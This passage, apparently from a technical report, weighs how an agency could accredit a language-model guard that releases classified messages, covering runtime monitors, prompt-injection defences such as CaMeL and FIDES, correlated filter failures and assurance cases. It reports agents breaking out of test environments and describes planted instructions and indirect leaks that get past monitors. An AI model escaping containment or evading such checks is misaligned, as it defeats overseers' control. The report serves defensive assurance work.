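Limiting the amount of information released does not limit how sensitive each bit is. An honest model might correctly enter the name of a well-known port on a day when the use of that port reveals an operation. People have to choose the form's permitted values so that they are harmless whenever they are true, including in combination. The agency also loses any information in the prose that the form has no field for.

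### A simple monitor over a complex component

Engineers have used a related approach, called *runtime assurance*, in aircraft and spacecraft. In the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a complex and unverified controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system and switches to a simpler, verified controller before the system leaves a defined safe range. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a version in which the monitor returns control to the AI component once it recovers.

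Runtime assurance is attractive because its safety argument concerns the monitor and the fallback. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), developers should then be able to retrain or replace the complex component without repeating the argument. The draft also warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible. In a guard, for example, a monitor that proves every field is on a list works with any model. But if the evidence for a monitor is that it caught 99 per cent of one model's mistakes, testers would have to measure the rate again for a new model, which may make different mistakes.

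Runtime assurance suits a guard better than an aircraft in one respect, because a guard can fall back on holding the message for an officer, whereas an aircraft's backup controller has to keep it flying.

The monitor is the difficult part, because nobody has a numerical limit for how much a paragraph reveals, as an aircraft's monitor has for height and speed. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute because, as *GURU* notes, confidence estimates become less reliable when inputs differ from the training data. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-proposed changes in cloud systems, acknowledges this limit. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but assurance about the meaning of a change is only probabilistic.

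A second neural model could act as the monitor. However, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires more confidence in a monitor than in the component it watches, and therefore considers it reasonable to keep machine learning out of monitors.

### Information-flow control for language-model agents

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, protect AI agents against *prompt injection*, the kind of planted instruction used in AISI's competitions. For a guard, the planted text might be "an officer has already cleared this message". Both build on the 2023 *Dual LLM pattern*, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). The pattern separates the model that plans actions from the one that reads untrusted text.

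*CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, describes how the original works:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, extracts information from untrusted material.
3. Conventional software runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each action, such as sending an email, a policy function examines the tags and allows or denies it.

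Planted instructions can corrupt what the quarantined model extracts, but they cannot change the plan.

FIDES, from Microsoft, uses similar labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for combining them. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both. FIDES stores untrusted results in named variables so that the planning model does not see them. When the planner needs information about them, it can query a separate model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

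Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workplaces and services. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. None succeeded when conventional software enforced the policies. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
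|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Unweighted average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, but 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent. With the stronger o1 model, its lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points.

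CaMeL's reported drop in performance is smaller. Its designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported in 2025 that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The two designs used different models and policies, so these results do not show which is better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL's drop in performance will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

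A guard that uses labels still needs a trusted component. Anything a model derives from a Secret document inherits the document's permitted readers, so the policy, like the star property, prevents the agent from sending it to someone with a lower clearance. To release a summary, the designer has to add an exception, and whatever decides when the exception applies is a trusted subject.

FIDES allows exceptions based on the size of an answer. A policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because the text can then influence the agent by only one bit. That is a sensible compromise when the question is whether an email contains a meeting request. In a guard, the question would be whether a message is releasable, and that one bit is the entire decision. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still make the separate model answer wrongly.

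The labels also miss some indirect leaks. FIDES controls the data that an agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emails a partner only when a secret file mentions a certain ship, the email's arrival reveals something about the file, even if the text is only "good morning". Costa and colleagues considered a stronger rule that would prevent this, but the rule would essentially stop an agent from writing anything public after reading something secret.

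These systems could still protect the software around a guard's model, for example by stopping a message from causing an agent to fetch and attach another secret file.

### Filters that fail together

A second filter, like the redundant filters in the NSA's RAIN principles, helps only if it catches messages the first one misses. The table shows the effect for two filters that each miss 1 per cent of non-releasable messages.

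| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Both miss | Wrong releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 18 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 183 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 913 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1,825 |

Filters can fail together even if their developers work separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Eckhardt and Lee which showed that nobody can assume, as a matter of principle, that failures are independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2 per cent of non-releasable messages are hard, and each of two filters has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a hard one and misses nothing else. Each filter then misses 1 per cent of non-releasable messages overall. Both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 0.5 per cent of all non-releasable messages.

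Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether the 27 programs mentioned earlier failed independently, and rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Programmers at two universities had written the programs separately from the same specification, and the programs were individually very reliable. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson looked for the causes of the shared failures and concluded that small differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce these failures. However, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Hatton later showed that using several versions may still give useful gains in reliability even if the versions aren't independent.

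Language models may share more than those programmers did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. An agency that bought the two best models might therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

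Those percentages do not give a guard's joint miss rate, because Kim and colleagues measured how often models agreed when both were wrong, and two filters that wrongly release the same message always agree. A better measure is how often every model fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on the same 1.6 per cent of questions, or about 1 in 60. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have failed on only about 1 in 33,000. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

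*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. An error in an answer key would make every model look wrong, so both studies could overstate the shared failures.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) is closer to the case of a guard, because it tested seven defences against people trying to misuse a chatbot. The defences' agreement averaged 0.31 on a scale where independent defences would score 0. Some attacks were easier or harder for all of them to stop, as in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis, and the study did not attribute the agreement to how particular defences were paired.

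Adding more filters has diminishing returns. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that if models' errors remain positively correlated, there is a limit to how much independent evidence extra models can add. If the correlation between every pair is 0.5, the formula used earlier for grouped test messages shows that ten models provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and that no number of models can provide more than two independent ones would.

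False alarms accumulate too. If any of three filters can block a message and each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the releasable ones, the guard will wrongly block 95 to 285 messages a day, depending on how much the errors overlap. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it used classifiers to detect changes in incoming text. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, and the best pair detected 48. Adding a third detected no more changes, and each extra classifier can add false alarms.

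Two different kinds of check, such as a word list and a neural model, may share fewer failures than two neural models. But a tester has to measure how often both miss the same input, because multiplying their separate miss rates could make the guard look 50 times safer than it is.

### Trusting the architecture instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in critical software, make the best-developed case for relying on design in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They start from the principle that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would minimise trust in the learned components by having layers of simpler systems check them. Conventional engineering could give high assurance for some of those layers.

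*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". Safe AI means trying to make the model itself trustworthy, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is intrinsically difficult and usually provides little credible assurance. They would instead treat the model as an untrusted black box and ask what harm its outputs could do in a particular system.

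This position fits the evidence about neural models well, because evaluators can establish more about a 200-line checker than about the model behind it. A developer can also replace the model without losing the evidence about the checker.

But the approach works only if outputs are easier to check than to produce. A computer may take hours to find a workable school timetable, while a short program can confirm in a second that no two lessons clash. Release decisions are no easier to check than to make, because checking whether a paragraph reveals anything classified is the same task as deciding whether to release it.

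Bloomfield and Rushby expect that when AI provides most of a system's function, checking its output will probably require more AI. They add that correctness is often hard even to specify for general language models. They call for research on AI-based checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and "demonstrably more reliable". If a developer could demonstrate this for a checker of release decisions, the agency could use the checker as the guard and drop the first model. But the demonstration would involve all the problems of testing, verification and explanation that the first model did.

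An agency may get more from this approach by changing what it sends. Suppose analysts could themselves put 8,000 of the 10,000 daily messages into fixed forms that a small verified program could check. Officers would then read the remaining 2,000, which would take about 33 hours of work a day instead of 167, and no neural model would have to judge whether any message was releasable.

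## How could an accrediting official combine the evidence?

An accrediting official could combine the evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The overall claim can be no more certain than its least certain part, so a verified kernel cannot make up for an uncertain miss rate. On today's evidence, an official could defend approving a model that is only allowed to block messages, but the case for a model that releases free text on its own would be too weak.

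### Who decides, and under what rules

An *authorizing official* decides whether a US national-security system may operate. A security control assessor first reviews the owner's evidence. The official can then authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or refuse. The owner tracks any remaining known risks in a *plan of action and milestones*, which lists each weakness and the planned repair.

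The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) adapts this process to AI. Under the guide, the hardware and software that host a model need an authorization, but the model does not. The model's developers assess it separately and add the results to the system's file, including the model's origin, training background, scan results and test results.

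According to DoD, authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. This division of responsibility leaves a gap for a guard, because a guard's miss rate is a security property. DoD also expects that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization, though the official makes the final decision. An official who approves a guard should therefore state that a new model does require one. A plan of action is also a poor fit, because owners are supposed to close the weaknesses it lists, and nobody can set a date for finding a formal specification of a correct release.

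The Department of War (2025), the Defense Department under its new name, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to follow the Risk Management Framework. The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and relies on continuous automated monitoring instead of occasional assessments. About six weeks later, CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, still listed NIST's guide to the older framework in a policy chart, so the framework has not disappeared from the rules. Automated monitoring could quickly detect a changed weights file, but it could not recognise a wrong release without judging the message's content.

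Other recent US rules and projects for AI mostly concern different problems:

- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI, which federal agencies must now call "super intelligence". It has produced a concept paper and a draft outline for predictive models, a category that would include a guard's classifier. In the outline, NIST (2026) was still asking which controls to include.
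- Congress has ordered the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) lists poisoned data, tampering and accidental exposure of data among the risks it must address.
- A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 covers software that developers write with AI. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

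These measures could help an agency protect a guard's model from tampering. The official would still have to decide what miss rate is acceptable and what evidence is enough to show that the model meets it. DoD acknowledges that there is no single answer to which criteria are sufficient.

### What an assurance case contains

The best-known kind of assurance case is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments about whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and the same method works for security.

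An assurance case starts with a claim precise enough that it could be shown to be false. The author divides it into smaller claims, explains why together they are enough to support the main claim, and gives evidence for each. Many specialists also record *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong.

For a version of the example guard that releases messages on its own, the main claim could be: "In this installation, the guard makes no more than one wrong release a year, including any that a sender causes deliberately." The argument is that the main claim is true if the five claims below are true.

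| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only messages the guard has released can reach the lower network | Kernel proof, code review, laboratory assessment | An administrator may configure the kernel wrongly |
| The guard runs the model that evaluators tested | Hashes of the weights, prompt and software | Someone may have poisoned the training data earlier |
| Accidental wrong releases stay within their share of the limit | Large test on labelled messages | Labels may be wrong, or current traffic may differ |
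| Deliberate wrong releases stay within their share | Red-team results, limits on retries | A better attacker may practise on a similar model |
| The other claims remain true during operation | Planted messages, sampling, change control | Recipients may learn something that makes an old kind of message revealing |

The owner's limit has to cover accidents and deliberate leaks together. If the official allots half of it to accidents, the permitted miss rate in ordinary traffic falls to 1 in 365,000. A test with no misses would then need about 1.09 million non-releasable messages instead of 547,000.

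Suppose the official is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. Without assuming independence, the official can still use a lower limit:

- P(all true) ≥ 1 − the sum of each claim's chance of being false

This gives 75 per cent. Now suppose the official is 99 per cent sure about each of the network path, the model's identity and the controls during operation, 95 per cent sure about accidents, but only 50 per cent sure about deliberate leaks. The chance that the whole case is true is then between 42 and 50 per cent, and more work on the kernel proof would hardly change it.

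The percentages are still judgements. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed more elaborate methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. An official can use the calculation to find the weak part of a case, but should not treat 75 per cent as a measured probability.

### What can replace each requirement

The next table lists the main A1 and EAL7 requirements and the evidence an agency could offer in their place. The model mostly fails the first four requirements because nobody can state the release rule or divide the model into parts with known purposes.

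| Requirement | Substitute evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal policy model (A1, EAL7) | Formal model of the software around the neural model | Every message goes through the checks, and the default is to block | Whether the checks judge content correctly |
| Formal functional specification (A1, EAL7) | Interface specification and a maximum miss rate, judged by a panel of officers | Evaluators can test a definite claim | Whether the panel is right |
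| Modular, layered design (A1, EAL7) | Probes and circuit tracing | Some decisions depend on suitable or unsuitable features | Most of the model's calculations |
| Minimal complexity (A1, EAL7) | A small kernel and simple conventional checks | Strong claims about those parts | The complexity of the model |
| Mapping to the implementation (A1, EAL7) | Review of the program that runs the model; reproducible training | The weights came from the declared data and training program | What the weights do |
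| Rigorous test coverage (EAL7) | Large random sample of labelled traffic | A limit on the average miss rate | New subjects and deliberately disguised messages |
| Independent confirmation of all tests (EAL7) | Deterministic configuration that evaluators can rerun | The developer reported the results accurately | Whether the labels are right |
| Penetration testing (A1, EAL7) | Red-teaming with all hours recorded | An upper limit on the effort an attack needs | Whether a better attacker needs less |
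| Covert-channel analysis (A1) | Fixed forms, standard layout, limits on the number of messages | A limit on hidden information in forms | Hidden meanings in ordinary prose |
| Configuration control (A1) | Hashes, and a saved set of tests for every version | Nobody has made an undeclared change | Side effects of declared retraining |
| Trusted distribution (A1) | Developer's signature on the weights and software | The customer has the developer's version | Flaws present before the developer signed it |

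The substitutes for configuration control and trusted distribution are nearly as good as the originals, but those for a specification and a design analysis are much weaker. A wrong release is most likely to come from the model's judgement. Counting the rows that have some evidence would therefore make the guard look safer than it is.

### Two decisions on the same model

Suppose an agency has a model that missed none of 10,000 non-releasable test messages and asks the official for permission to use it.

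In the first request, officers must still approve every message, and the model can then block some of those they approve. The official does not need a claim about the model's miss rate, because the model cannot release anything by itself. The case for approval depends on the surrounding software and on whether officers become less careful. The agency can measure the officers' miss rate with planted messages before and after it installs the model. If that rate stays about the same, the main drawback is that some messages will be wrongly blocked. The official could approve this request with evidence that evaluators can already produce, although the agency would save little labour.

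The second request is for the model to release messages without an officer. The same test supports only a limit of about 55 wrong releases a year and provides no evidence about senders who disguise their messages, so the official would have to refuse or change the request. One alternative is a *shadow trial*, in which the model records what it would have done while officers make the real decisions. This exposes no extra information and produces labelled results on current traffic, but collecting enough results to test the owner's full limit would take about three years.

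Brian Hermann of the Defense Information Systems Agency expects a similar progression in network defence, with people approving AI-generated rules at first and later letting some take effect automatically. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* reports his view that the Defense Department does not yet know how to be confident that such decisions "could be accredited". He accepts that automatic rules will probably not be perfect. That may be tolerable when an operator can withdraw a bad rule, but an operator cannot take back information that a model has wrongly released.

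### Conditions of approval

If an official did let a model release some messages on its own, the approval should state exactly what it covers. The conditions below use the example guard's traffic as an illustration.

The agency could begin with short supply messages in one language, without attachments. Conventional software can enforce the length, format and list of senders, but not the subject, because a malicious sender can label any text a supply message. A safer restriction is to connect the guard only to a system whose users have no access to the most damaging secrets. This would limit the harm from a wrong release even if the model failed completely.

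To limit retries, the guard could suspend an account after three blocked messages in a day, until an officer has read them. An honest user who sends 20 releasable messages a day, with a 1 per cent chance that each is blocked, would reach this limit about once in 1,000 days. The official should also require a check for similar messages from several accounts.

**Sampling.** Officers could read a random 2 per cent of released messages, about 188 a day, in roughly three hours. This would eventually reveal frequent wrong releases. If the guard made one a day, the sample would include about seven a year, and the first would appear after 50 days on average. Sampling could not confirm that the guard meets the owner's limit, because a single wrong release in a year has only a 2 per cent chance of being in the sample.

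Planted messages can supplement the sample, provided that conventional software stops any that the guard releases. If the guard received 20 planted messages a day for a year and blocked all of them, the results would support a limit of about 75 wrong releases a year.

One confirmed wrong release in the random sample should stop automatic release. A guard whose rate of wrong releases is exactly at the owner's limit has about a 2 per cent chance of producing such a finding in a year, whereas a guard that makes one wrong release a day is almost certain to produce one. A second officer should confirm each finding, because a reviewer who wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 releasable messages would raise about 69 false alarms a year.

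After the model is stopped, the guard should hold all messages for officers to review. The agency therefore has to keep enough trained reviewers, or decide in advance which messages can wait. If it has already moved its reviewers to other work, managers will be under pressure to restart the model before anyone understands what went wrong.

DoD advises system owners to define, before operation begins, the conditions for retraining. The owners of a guard should also define which other changes would end its approval.

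| Change | Effect on approval | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Void | Repeat the full test and red-teaming |
| New prompt or written release rules | Void | Repeat the full test and red-teaming |
| New GPU type, library or driver | Suspended | Rerun all test messages and old attacks; restore the approval only if every decision matches |
| Stricter threshold on the same score | Still valid | Measure how many more releasable messages the guard blocks |
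| Looser threshold | Void | Repeat the full test and red-teaming |
| New unit, subject or message format | Void for those messages | Have officers review them while the agency collects and labels a test sample |
| New recipients | Void for those recipients | Decide again which test messages are releasable |

A stricter threshold needs less new evidence because it can only remove messages from the set that the guard releases. Rerunning the 547,000-message test after a hardware change takes only hours and needs no new labels. A change in traffic is harder to notice. The agency could require commanders to report new operations, and could set limits on shifts in the topics and senders of the messages that the guard receives. The approval should also expire after a fixed period, in case nobody reports a gradual change.

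For a block-only model, most of these changes would not require a new authorization, though the agency should measure the officers' miss rate again after retraining.

### Precedents for approving learned components

#### Aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Conventional aviation software rules require developers to trace code back to requirements, which they can't do for learned weights. EASA's guidance therefore introduces *learning assurance*, a disciplined process for showing that a component has learned its task well enough.

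An applicant first defines the component's *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it will work. For a camera that finds runways, this might include weather, light, distance and angle. The applicant must then show that the data covers the domain, that the training process was sound, and that the finished model performs well on separate test data and under disturbances. If people still cannot fully explain the model, other parts of the aircraft can reduce the remaining risk.

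A guard's developer could adopt nearly all of this process. The main difficulty would be defining the domain, because engineers can measure light and distance but not everything a foreign intelligence service already knows. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal prepares only for AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. A guard that releases messages without an officer would have more independence than either, so approving it would be a harder decision.

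#### Online content

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is preparing to accredit software that detects terrorist material and child sexual abuse online. Many of these programs are classifiers that judge content, which makes them a closer match to a guard. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) lists sample questions and the evidence that would earn 0, 1 or 5 points for each.

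A developer who reports test results on limited data would get 1 point for technical performance. A score of 5 requires statistically robust, independently verified results from large, varied and representative tests. Developers would also have to show how their software handles difficult cases and uncertain predictions. A study of performance over less than six months earns 1 point, and Ofcom prefers studies of more than a year. If the software was accredited before, the application must list the versions and significant changes since then.

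Ofcom makes the false-positive rate, the share of harmless content that the software wrongly flags, a mandatory measure. The miss rate (the share of harmful content that it fails to flag) is only one of several other relevant measures. A guard would need the opposite emphasis, because wrongly blocking a message usually does less damage than releasing a secret. An official who adopted the scoring system should also set a minimum score for each question, so that good documentation could not offset a poor miss rate.

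Some of the sample questions allow for developers who cannot see the data that someone else used to train their model. These developers must look for other evidence and, if they find none, explain why. An agency that builds a guard on a purchased language model would have the same problem. An explanation might be acceptable for a tool whose decisions people can reverse, but it would not help rule out a backdoor in a guard.

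#### Training of new AI models

In September 2026, after its agents had broken out of test environments, OpenAI proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

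The proposed evidence concerns three safeguards: training against misbehaviour, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of the training data, repeated red-teaming of the test environments, and tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Developers would also set thresholds at which training must stop and track whether models recognise tests. The guidelines do not cover a model's use after training. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

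The procedure may be more useful to a guard's accrediting official than the technical evidence. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. A guard could likewise stop releasing messages when nobody acknowledges an alert from its monitors. But these reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, so an agency should give at least one veto to someone outside the project.

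### Confirmation bias

Someone who sets out to show that a system is acceptable tends to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the 1986 experiment with 27 versions of a program, made this objection to safety cases in 2011. She wanted analysts to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 supports her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. An agency could make the same mistake with a guard that had run for years without a known leak, since the owner may never learn of a leak.

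One remedy is *eliminative argumentation*, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A team lists the reasons why a claim could be false and becomes more confident in the claim only as evidence removes them. This makes it harder to leave out an awkward problem, but the team can list only the doubts it has thought of. A separate team should therefore write the opposing case, with its own budget and no reward for approval. For the example guard, that team would argue that the guard makes more than one wrong release a year.

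Bloomfield and Rushby, who also use defeaters, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. A guard that averages one wrong release in ten years would have a 99.5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a test of 10,000 non-releasable messages. A guard exactly at the owner's limit would have a 94.7 per cent chance, so a perfect result would be almost no help in telling them apart. With 547,000 messages, the chances would be 74 and 5 per cent, and a perfect result would favour the better guard by about 15 to 1.

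The official should also see every failed test. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model, all exactly at the owner's limit, and tests each on its own set of 547,000 messages, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A case that mentions only the passing version would look convincing. The agency can prevent this by registering each version and its pass mark with the official before testing begins.
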